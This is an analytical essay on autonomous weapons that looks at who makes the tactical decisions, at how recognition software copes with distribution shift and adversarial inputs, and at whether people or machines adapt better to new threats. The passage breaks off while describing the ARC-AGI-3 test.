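# Human Tactical Judgement in Autonomous Weapons, and Whether Machines Can Adapt to New Threats

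## Autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and unfamiliar conditions

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Machines began to take over parts of an attack long before people talked about AI in war. The American Fido torpedo, first used in combat in May 1943, detected the sound of German submarines and steered towards it. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts it as the first mass-produced US weapon with autonomous functions in the attack itself.

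Two pressures have pushed militaries towards greater autonomy in weapons. More missiles can arrive at once than a crew can track, and electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or exploiting radio, radar and satellite navigation signals) can cut the link between a drone and the person flying it.

People disagree about how autonomous weapons affect human tactical judgement. Tactical judgement means deciding, in a particular fight, what to attack, when and how, and when to stop or change method. Some argue that people still exercise it because they design the weapon, set its mission and choose when to launch it. Others want a person closer to the fight because they think people cope with new threats better than current AI does. A third group expects engineers to build machines that can adapt to such threats.

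### Who selects the target

Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The one above comes from the glossary of *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also been called the Department of War since 2025. The glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The operator is the person who launches, supervises or steers the weapon; the commander is the person who authorises its use and sets its mission and limits. The glossary also defines a subclass of autonomous weapons, called operator-supervised, in which the operator can step in and end an engagement.

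Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selects its targets, not on how technically sophisticated it is. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that a person chose the target or a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is a class of targets, and a weapon sent against a class is autonomous.

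Much of the public debate uses a different vocabulary. With a human in the loop, the weapon carries out a step and waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, it runs through the whole sequence while a person watches and can abort. With a human out of the loop, it does so unsupervised. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is inexact because a missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though it may be impossible to call back after launch.

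Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the loop language for this reason. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he points out that "human in the loop" appears nowhere in it. The phrase suggests continuous oversight, which ordinary guided missiles never had, so he prefers to speak of human judgement before launch. The phrase alone also doesn't make clear whether a person starts each action or makes the large decisions, and speakers use it for both. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 uses it for systems in which a person initiates each action, and foresees a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

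### The decisions inside one engagement

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can follow. In that mode it is a supervised autonomous weapon.

The second is a radar-homing missile, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered US service in the early 1980s and never saw combat. A crew fired it along a bearing towards an enemy ship, with only an estimate of the range. If the missile had found nothing by the end of its run, it began a radar search of the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since the launch. CNAS classes it as an autonomous weapon with a bounded search. (The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, homes on radar in another sense: it detects the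 emissions of enemy radars and attacks their source.)

The third is the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone. In its earlier versions, an operator did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. The drone is semi-autonomous because its terminal guidance, the software that steers it over the last stretch to its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after the radio link failed.

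Soldiers call the steps from first detection to attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. When discussing judgement, it helps to divide this sequence into decisions and add one that comes after the attack.

| Decision | Phalanx, automatic mode | Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile | Early Switchblade 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search | Crew positions the ship; machine scans around it | Crew sets bearing and range; machine flies the search pattern | Operator |
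| What counts as a target | People, in advance | People, in advance | Operator |
| Whether to attack this one | Machine, unless the operator overrides it | Machine | Operator |
| How to approach | Machine aims and times its fire | Machine, within a preset plan | Operator, then machine in the final dive |
| When to abort | Operator or machine | Machine, by preset limits | Operator, until the dive or the loss of the link |
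| What to change next time | People | People | People |

The third row separates the two autonomous weapons from the semi-autonomous one. In every column of the second row, people define the target, but this gives them less control than it appears to, because the machine still has to apply the definition to each object its sensors detect. In the older autonomous weapons, as CNAS describes them, the software compared the object's features with a library of approved targets and did not fire if nothing matched. This method depends on whether an object in the field resembles its entry in the library. Even the Switchblade's software has a small recognition problem, since it must keep tracking the right object until impact.

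After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a small searching munition, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, to find mobile missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles and strike whatever matched its target library. Tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of hitting the wrong thing too high, especially as the search area or flight time grew. A larger area contains more objects that nobody considered when compiling the library. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an archive copy of the US directive, requires a weapon to finish within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or ask the operator.

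Some weapons are hard to classify as either semi-autonomous or autonomous. The Pentagon counts a missile that locks on only after launch as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether drones that now look for single tanks are still attacking the group that a person selected.

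Whether a weapon operates autonomously depends as much on how people use it as on its design. Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, can run an entire mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use.

The definitions may change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data and picks targets should itself count as a weapon, regardless of which drone or missile carries out the strike.

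### Four ways for conditions to become unfamiliar

Engineers train recognition software on examples. Write $x$ for an input, such as a camera image, and $y$ for the correct label, such as "tank" or "lorry". The training examples follow a joint probability distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, which describes how often each image occurs together with each label. The images and objects that the weapon meets in the field follow a distribution $P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. Distribution shift is the case in which the two differ:

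$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y)$$

A test score is an average over examples. If those examples resemble the training data, the score measures only how well the system performs in conditions like those it was trained on. Engineers call a system brittle when its performance drops sharply in other conditions.

A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and in the simplest cases one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use this to classify the distribution shifts that concern safety engineers.

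With **changed inputs** (covariate shift), $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. For example, a drone's vision model is trained on daytime images and then used at night. A tank should still be labelled a tank, but the model has seen few images like these. Fog, a blurred lens or a vibrating camera mount can cause the same kind of shift.

**Changed base rates** (label shift). $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ does not. Suppose a recogniser flags 90 per cent of tanks and, wrongly, 5 per cent of civilian lorries. If half the vehicles in training were tanks, about 95 per cent of its alarms were correct. Send it over a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, and the proportion of correct alarms becomes

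$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15.$$

Lorries now set off more than five in six alarms, although the recogniser identifies each kind of vehicle as well as before. Hodge and colleagues also include under this heading the arrival of a class missing from the training data. A new type of enemy vehicle would be an example, and a recogniser with a fixed list of labels can only give it a wrong label.

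**Changed meaning** (concept shift) occurs when the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, stays the same but the correct label for a given input, described by $P(y\mid x)$, changes. For example, if an army captures enemy armoured vehicles and puts its own crews in them, the vehicles look the same in images, but the correct label changes from "enemy" to "friend". A better camera doesn't help, because the images don't show whose crew is inside.

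**Inputs chosen by an enemy.** The three categories above come from a field that mostly deals with weather, worn sensors and new surroundings. An enemy, unlike these, tries to cause errors. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article by West, Keene and colleagues for the Australian Army's research centre, describes an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. The system's training data included no people who moved like that.

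Formally, this is also a change in $P(x)$, but here an enemy chooses the inputs. An ordinary test estimates the average error of a recogniser $f$ over a distribution, $\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$. If $A(y)$ is the set of appearances an enemy can give to an object of kind $y$, the enemy will pick one that the recogniser gets wrong, so the relevant figure is closer to $\max_{x\in A(y)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}$. A recogniser that errs on one image in a thousand has an excellent average, but it may still fail every time against an opponent who knows which images those are and can reproduce them. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures among the causes of weapon failure, alongside coding errors and human error. Unlike coding errors, countermeasures can change in response to engineers' fixes.

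Real changes usually fall into more than one category. A move to a new theatre of war, for example, can alter the light, the mix of vehicles and the significance of a given vehicle. Conditions can also be unfamiliar to the machine even though its designers foresaw them. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between the conditions that designers specified for a system and the part of those conditions that the trained model actually covers. Their example is a self-driving car built for Europe. A Chinese road sign is outside the car's specification, while a rare European sign is within it, but the car may still misread the European sign because the training set contained few pictures of it. The military equivalent would be a vehicle that appears in every recognition manual but in only a handful of the training images.

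The formula must be extended for systems that choose actions, because they have no correct labels $y$. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The result is a learned policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Conditions can still change in what the system senses, as when night falls, or in how the world responds to its actions. Hodge and colleagues give a change in the grip of a vehicle's tyres as an example of the second kind. An air combat policy trained against simulated aircraft would also face the second kind if the real opponent could turn more tightly than the simulated ones.

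### Flexibility, robustness and adaptation

West and colleagues distinguish adaptation from flexibility and robustness, though in everyday speech "adaptable" can describe almost any good response to change. Flexibility is the ability to choose among options specified beforehand, as when a multi-role aircraft switches between its planned jobs. Robustness is the ability to keep working despite disturbance, as when an armoured vehicle withstands repeated hits. Adaptation is a change of method in response to something observed, and the new method may be one that nobody had listed.

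A response to jamming can be robust, flexible or adaptive. A radio that still gets through is robust, and one that switches to a preset reserve channel is flexible. At a NATO exercise that West and colleagues describe, jamming disabled the main control links of a unit of robotic vehicles. Overnight, before the next day's mission, technicians installed communications modules on other frequencies and an optical link that the jamming could not affect. People made this adaptation, though the vehicles' flexible, modular design let them do it quickly.

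A learned policy is hard to classify in this scheme. It usually stays fixed once training ends, so it resembles a very long menu of preset actions. Yet it can produce an action that no designer wrote down, in a situation that no designer foresaw. West and colleagues accept that a flexible system can adapt when it switches methods in response to an observed change in its surroundings or the enemy. By that standard, a fixed policy could count as adapting if its inputs include signs that the old method has stopped working.

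Adaptation can happen during an engagement, through a change of method mid-fight, or between engagements, through retraining or new software, equipment or tactics. West and colleagues consider adaptation during an engagement unrealistic for machines with current technology, though they offer no experiment to support this judgement about what an army can field. They concentrate on adaptation between engagements, with updates ideally reaching the field within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. They notice a similar split among people, since Australian doctrine encourages soldiers to change tactics on the spot but gives them no authority to modify their hardware or software as quickly.

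In the table of decisions, "how to approach" and "when to abort" belong to the shorter timescale, and "what to change next time" belongs to the longer one. A weapon could therefore make every decision during a fight and still depend entirely on people to be of any use in the next one.

Arguments about these weapons often confuse the question of who decides with the question of whether people or software cope better with something new. Suppose the operator of a Switchblade picks out a tank, and the terminal guidance then loses it because its camouflage pattern was absent from the training data. A person made the decision, but the software failed to cope. If a decoy fools the operator, the same person made the decision and failed to cope. A Phalanx in automatic mode selects which missile to fire at, but people have to make any changes to its software for a new kind of missile. Proof that a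 commander authorised a launch establishes who is responsible for it, but not how the seeker will perform against a ship unlike any in its library. If people were proven to handle surprises better than software, that would be a reason to keep them involved, but it would not show that they are involved now.

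## The view that people still make the tactical decisions

People make most of the decisions behind an autonomous attack before they launch the weapon. Deveraux (2026) builds on this in *A Human-Centric Framework*, arguing that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux, a US Army major who does research at the Army War College, thinks the debate has focused on the last moments of a strike and overlooked the earlier decisions. He quotes Joseph Chapa, a former AI ethics chief at the US Air Force, who wrote that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Deveraux would include the weapon's whole design and use in the loop.

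His claim conflicts with the 2013 call by Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, a phrase many campaigners took up. Wood (2026), a philosopher, replies that if this means a person must take part in or watch every attack, it would outlaw missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. The US government also avoids the phrase. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) contrasts "control" with the American requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement. People who favour such weapons are not the only ones who consider a weapon's whole life cycle. At UN talks in March 2026, several states pressed for binding language on human judgement and control covering the entire life cycle, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

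### The argument and its premises

Horowitz claims only that an accountable person authorises every use of force, which is a narrower claim than Deveraux's. He imagines a future air-to-air missile, fired where jamming has cut all communications. A commander has authorised the use of force, and an operator launches the missile, which Horowitz counts as human judgement at the tactical level. The missile then switches on its seeker, searches for a target with image-recognition software and steers into the target. Nobody can overrule the missile during this process. Horowitz thinks the only new thing here is a smarter seeker. He takes the same view of a pilotless aircraft sent to hunt enemy bombers, since the commander who sent it is accountable for what it does.

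*Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a Just Security article by the legal scholar Lena Trabucco, presents control as more dispersed. Developers choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator's screen will show. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and within what limits. Operators guide and observe it, and end engagements. The article condenses a three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies*, in which Trabucco examines who decides what, and when, at each stage. She thinks a commander's limits on a mission can matter more than a last-minute intervention, and that operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved.

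Wood gives a philosophical argument for this view, using the example of an office thermostat. Someone who sets the thermostat controls the temperature without switching the heating on and off. Wood then imagines a more advanced thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels, improves with practice and takes new settings only in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers as a result. Wood argues that the owner forgot a duty to the colleague but never lost control of the thermostat.

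Wood calls such a device "will-extending" because its user understands it well enough to carry out an intention through it. Software that recommends targets is instead "will-offloading" if the person who presses the button merely defers to it, because that person has stopped deciding. An unsupervised weapon could therefore be under firmer human control than one that needs a tired officer's approval.

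These reasons fit together into a single argument, though none of the four writers sets it out in these steps:

1. A weapon has no aims of its own. It carries out a process that its hardware, software and settings determine.
2. People choose the hardware, software and settings, and the place and time of use.
3. A trained person who will answer for the result authorises each use.
4. The people who made these choices foresaw the kind of situation that the weapon meets, and knew roughly what it would do there.
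5. Anyone who foresees a kind of situation, and fixes in advance what a weapon will do in it, has decided what the weapon does when such a situation arises.

Therefore people make the tactical decisions, and the weapon carries them out.

### A munition sent to hunt tanks

Interviewed by Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz described a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys it. It flies to its area, switches on a seeker and runs images through a classifier trained on Russian tanks, ignoring everything until one matches. Nobody can recall it. Wood discusses a similar weapon, sent to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. It can tell tanks from cars but not reliably from bulldozers.

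Suppose a brigade has such a munition and expects enemy tanks to cross a farming valley during the night. Its commander allows the munition to search an area five kilometres by five for at most 40 minutes, after which it must destroy itself if it has found no target. The operator launches it at 1 a.m., it starts searching at 1.10, and it hits a tank at 1.35. The times are invented for the example.

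| Decision | Who made it | Time before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Which sensors to fit, and which images to train the classifier on | Developers | 2 years |
| Whether the weapon is reliable and lawful enough to field | Testers, lawyers and senior officials | 1 year |
| What counts as a target on this mission, and how close the match must be | Commander's staff, within options that the developers built | 6 hours |
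| Where and when to search (at night, when farmers should be indoors) | Commander's staff | 6 hours |
| Whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the mission | Commander | 2 hours |
| Whether to launch now | Operator | 35 minutes |
| Which part of the square to search first | Software, from a preset pattern | 25 minutes |
| Whether this object is a tank | Software | 5 seconds |
| Whether to attack it or go on searching | Software, by a preset rule | 4 seconds |
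| At what angle to dive | Software | 3 seconds |
| Whether to break off | Software, by preset limits | Until impact |

Deveraux has a good case if one looks at how much people decide. They choose the target type, the place, the hour and the acceptable risk, leaving little to the software. But all these decisions are about kinds of things, such as tanks in a certain valley on a certain night, and no person ever considered the particular tank that the munition hit.

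The last human decision came 35 minutes before the strike. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour crosses the square in ten minutes, so the traffic in it could have changed completely more than three times between launch and impact.

### When the launcher does not know the target

The operator in the example did not know which tank the munition would hit or when, so it is natural to doubt that the operator decided on the attack. Defenders of the view answer that soldiers have long used weapons without such knowledge. Deveraux's best precedent is the CAPTOR, a Cold War seabed mine that released a torpedo when it detected a submarine by sound but did not react to surface ships. Its designers had decided what would trigger it, and the people who laid it chose the location. Horowitz points to missiles that home in on radars. The pilot fires believing there is a legitimate target, but the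 radar may be on the roof of a school. Wood's example is a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting, without knowing whom the fragments will hit.

These comparisons show that not knowing the exact target doesn't make a weapon uncontrolled or its use unacceptable, so they answer the charge that autonomous weapons change human responsibility in an unprecedented way. They give less support to the claim that people still make the tactical decisions. A grenade's fragments scatter more or less at random, and nobody would call their paths tactical decisions. But selecting one vehicle over another, as an autonomous weapon does, is the sort of decision that a human tank-hunting crew would have had to make.

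Deveraux runs into this difficulty himself when he writes that a mine could make its final target selection "without human control", which is hard to reconcile with people always being in control. Presumably he means that people control the weapon's use as a whole, not the single attack. But he also wants to redefine the loop so that no weapon could fall outside human control, and a definition that covers every weapon doesn't help a commander predict how a particular munition will behave in a particular valley. He wants the wider loop, however, in order to write rules on training, launch authority, restrictions and investigations, and those rules could be useful whatever one calls the loop.

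### When things change after the launch

A decision made six hours before a strike cannot take account of what has happened in those six hours. Farmers may have started a night harvest because rain is coming, or a friendly patrol may have taken a wrong turning into the valley. Under the Dutch "wider loop" approach, commanders exercise human control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise it as overly permissive because of this kind of gap between planning and attack.

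One reply is to keep the gap small. Wood lists several ways to do so: a precise time and place of attack, a short range, a timer that shuts the weapon down after an hour. The other reply is that an order can contain conditions. Just before an attack, the munition's sensors detect some facts $s$ but cannot detect other relevant facts $z$, such as a surrender negotiated by radio. The commander's order and the software together amount to a rule $\pi$, and the munition does $\pi(s)$. The attack can therefore depend on an $s$ that nobody knew at launch. If the rule forbids attacks on vehicles with a certain marking, the munition will not attack a vehicle that someone marked ten minutes earlier, provided that the sensors can read the marking.

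It cannot respond to $z$, though a person with a radio might. Its response to $s$ is only as good as the thought somebody gave to such cases beforehand. In one of Deveraux's own scenarios, drones watch a road that the enemy must use to bring up fuel and ammunition, and their settings might allow them to attack any group of three or more vehicles. Three aid lorries would also meet that condition. Deveraux would add time limits and have people observe when they can, but he accepts that some strikes could happen without anyone knowing, and he proposes later reconnaissance to check the results. Without it, a commander might never learn that the rule had failed, and would send the drones out the next night with the same settings.

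### Responsibility, control and authorship

The word "decide" covers three different relations between a person and an attack. A person has responsibility for an attack if they must answer for its result. They have control if they can change the outcome, by changing the settings or calling the attack off. They have authorship of the tactic if they worked out the method. A sniper normally has all three, but in ordinary command they are divided between people. A colonel who orders a captain to take a hill answers for the attack and can halt it, but if the captain thinks of going round by the stream bed, the tactic is the captain's.

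In the tank example, the commander is responsible throughout. The commander has control until the launch, and afterwards only through what the staff and the developers built in. Authorship is mixed, since the staff thought of searching at night and the developers wrote the search pattern. Nobody wrote down how the classifier tells a tank from a lorry, because that came from training.

Horowitz's argument is about responsibility, and on that ground it is strong. A commander can answer for an attack without having foreseen its details, just as the colonel does. But for the same reason it cannot show that the commander made the tactical decisions. (Horowitz doesn't need it to, since he is defending a policy and not a theory about who invents tactics.)

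Wood goes further, saying that people remain "authors" of everything they bring about through such weapons. Wood reasons that a machine has no will and makes no decisions, so only the human could be the author. That doesn't quite follow, because the lack of a rival author doesn't make the commander the author of a method that no one had thought of, and some methods may have no author.

The political theorist Schwarz raises a more radical doubt in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, arguing against the instrumentalist view that machines are neutral tools and the user stays in charge. Schwarz argues that in a system of sensors, networks and learning software, agency is spread across people and machines, and that the machines shape what the people notice and consider doing. With a program such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game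 Go, people can specify the outcome they want but do not control, and may not understand, how the program reaches it.

Wood argues that people need to know how a tool behaves in order to control it, but do not need to understand its inner workings, and that no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to moral reasons. This seems about right for the tank hunter, because its software makes few tactical choices beyond the order of its search and the angle of its dive, and people could predict the rest from tests. The argument is less convincing for a weapon that gets its tactics from reinforcement learning, because its designers may not have foreseen the manoeuvres it will use.

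### Control that belongs to nobody in particular

Suppose the munition destroys a bulldozer. The developers assumed that armies would use the munition far from farms and building sites. The staff assumed that the classifier could tell a bulldozer from a tank, and the operator assumed that somebody had checked. Each assumption might be reasonable on its own, but nobody decided to attack bulldozers or to accept the risk of attacking them.

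Critics fear that spreading control along a chain of people produces many such cases. The German research institute GIGA argues that dividing responsibility among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers creates an accountability void, because none of them understands or controls the system well enough to bear legal blame. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* adds that when software is opaque and unpredictable, it is very hard to prove that any of them acted with intent or negligence.

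Trabucco replies that states should stop giving vague assurances of human control and specify who exercises judgement, where and when. She says commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of bullets, but they must know the risks of the particular system. Wood is stricter, arguing that a person who sends out the tank hunter without knowing that it tends to target bulldozers is not extending their will, because competence is part of control.

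Examining the whole chain can also reveal failures that a focus on the operator would miss. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* describes a hypothetical drone that asks permission to strike a vehicle before it reaches a residential area. The drone attacks while the operator is still deliberating, killing six noncombatants. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful control, although the operator was not the one who made the drone able to fire without an answer.

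So the reply largely resolves the worry that there will be nobody to hold to account, since a state can name the commander in advance. But naming a commander doesn't give them the knowledge they need. In the bulldozer case, people had control only if the staff who knew the valley had also learned what the developers knew about their training images. Whether staff get such information depends on the particular army and its suppliers, so no general argument about the nature of weapons can establish that they do.

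### Whether anyone foresaw the situation

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that the people who designed and sent the weapon foresaw the kind of situation it meets. A munition that hit a school bus could still satisfy the first three premises, since it had no aims, people built and set it, and a trained officer authorised the launch. Under the fifth premise, those prior choices count as tactical decisions only if people foresaw the kind of situation the weapon met. Without that foresight, they are still responsible, but they have no more control over the weapon than a person has over a stone after throwing it.

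Whether the staff foresaw a "kind of situation" depends on how broadly the phrase is read. They foresaw everything that could happen if it means "a vehicle in the valley at night", but nothing if it means this tank in this ditch in this rain, which no one who gives an order foresees. A sensible standard in between is whether they foresaw the features that ought to change the decision. For example, a tank wrecked in last week's fighting may still look like a tank to a classifier. If the staff knew about the wrecks and accepted that the munition might be wasted on one, they decided to take that risk. If they never thought about the wrecks, the strike was a result of their choices but not something they chose.

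Those who hold this view concede much on this point. Wood assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because nobody can set limits in advance on behaviour that changes after launch. Trabucco accepts in Just Security that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings will change, and that testing cannot predict every outcome, especially against an adaptable enemy. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to imagine working well on a "cleaner" battlefield. He finds enemy ships and aircraft much more plausible targets than individual people, and thinks an autonomous tank would need close oversight and a restricted mission. Deveraux expects the first such weapons to operate far from civilians and friendly troops, and his scenarios assume large advances in targeting technology.

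Autonomous weapons have mostly been used in conditions that suit this view. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body concerned with the laws of war, reports that armed forces already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. It also reports that the limits on where they are used, and against which targets, are loosening. Winter (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, argues that such weapons should be used by people who can anticipate their effects, with fixed mission parameters and a defined area, but still considers direct human control the safest option. Effects are harder to anticipate for a staff sending a munition into a farming valley than for a Phalanx crew on the open sea. The crew has to anticipate missiles, aircraft and the occasional friendly helicopter, while the staff has to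 allow for harvests, wrecks, refugees and an enemy with every reason to do something unexpected.

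## The view that people adapt to new threats better than machines

Some soldiers think a person should stay close to the fight mainly because enemies do unexpected things. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues this for close ground combat, drawing on his time leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse the sensors. But a street in a war is full of rubble, burnt-out vehicles and civilians, and the enemy deliberately hides among them. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks soldiers tell these cases apart by inferring intent from behaviour and context, whereas software only compares pixels with patterns learned from past data.

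On such a street, people with different intentions can have the same posture. If $x$ is an image and $y$ is its label, "threat" or "no threat", then $P(y\mid x)$ can therefore stay near one half however good the camera is. A soldier also knows the context $c$, such as what happened there yesterday and whether the shops are open, and $P(y\mid x,c)$ may be close to 0 or 1. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and others treat this weakness in machines as temporary. Ramos replies that more data and computing power will not fix it. He would welcome AI that combines sensor feeds and points out contradictions, but he wants a person to make the decision to use lethal force.

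### The firefight in Khowst

In August 2009 Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Three platoons had landed on a ridge in the dark, and the Rangers had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

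This is an odd story to use in defence of human judgement, as Ramos partly admits when he says that AI might have changed the outcome. It doesn't compare people with machines. It also doesn't involve the skill he thinks machines lack, because the error was about who was at a certain spot, and nobody had to judge the intentions of a stranger in a window.

The incident does show how several reports can agree and still be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the movement was initially as likely to be friendly as hostile, and that each of the three sources was three times as likely to report an enemy when the movement was hostile as when it was friendly. If the sources erred independently, three reports would raise the odds of an enemy to $3^3=27$ to 1, or about 96 per cent. But if the snipers and gunners saw an enemy mainly because the intercepts had led them to expect one, their reports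 added little, and the odds stayed nearer 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Ramos doesn't say whether this happened. Software would have made the same mistake if it treated the three reports as independent, but might have caught it if it compared the target with the positions of friendly patrols.

The error was not an isolated one. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. The incident is a reason to have an accountable person in charge and to give that person better tools. Ramos needs other evidence to show that people adapt better than machines, and it matters whether he means that people are better now, that they always will be, or that they are better in the time a fight allows.

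### What people do when no rule fits

The psychology behind this view goes back to research on power stations and fires. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how operators run industrial plants, distinguished three levels of behaviour in a 1983 paper, *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic, like steering a car. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored instruction to take a particular action when a particular sign appears. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule fits. The person has to form a goal, build a mental model of the situation, and use the model to work out and test a plan.

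A vehicle crew whose jammer has always brought down attack drones might face one that keeps coming with the jammer on. At the rule-based level, the crew check that the jammer is working and turn up the power. At the knowledge-based level, someone wonders whether this drone uses a radio at all. Rasmussen's account therefore predicts that people can cope with a threat nobody has seen before, provided they notice that the old rule has failed and have time to reason from a mental model, which is slow and takes effort.

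Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, used these levels to divide work between people and machines. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) she added a fourth level, expertise, and arranged all four by how much uncertainty each can handle. Machines suit skill-based tasks if the sensors are good, and rule-based tasks if the rules cover the cases that arise. People should keep the knowledge-based and expert work, with computers to help them. She later applied the scheme to military systems in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017). On her account, a new threat makes a task more uncertain, so more of it should go to a person. The weakness of this prediction is that she based the division on what machines could do at the time, and a machine that could do knowledge-based reasoning would change it.

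Gary Klein, an American psychologist, studied how people make decisions when they have no time to reason at length. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about hard decisions. In about four-fifths of 156 decisions, the commanders recognised the kind of situation they were in, thought of a typical response, imagined carrying it out, and used it if they saw no problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. The researchers had expected the commanders to weigh options against each other, but they seldom did.

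When experts recognise a situation, they also form expectations about it, and they notice when events don't match. In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for such a fire. He ordered everyone out without knowing why. The fire was actually in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards.

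Klein's account predicts that an expert facing an unfamiliar threat may quickly sense that something is wrong but will be unsure what to do, having no stored response to it. It also predicts that an expert will miss a threat that looks like a familiar one. In Khowst, every cue matched a pattern that Ramos knew, an enemy closing on a patrol, so nothing seemed wrong.

Klein later examined the limits of intuition with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition should be trusted only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people have had long practice with feedback. Ramos distrusts machines in close combat because he considers it chaotic, deceptive and hard to predict. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, these are also reasons to distrust a soldier's intuition.

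### People and AI in unfamiliar games

Nobody has published a controlled contest between soldiers and AI against a weapon that neither had seen. The nearest substitute is a test on unfamiliar games, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of 135 abstract games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI on problems outside its training. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player must explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. This is close to Rasmussen's description of knowledge-based behaviour.

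The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing moves until the player acts. The AI scores higher by using fewer actions. If a typical successful person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI needs $a$, the AI scores about $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a cap, so an AI that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1 per cent.

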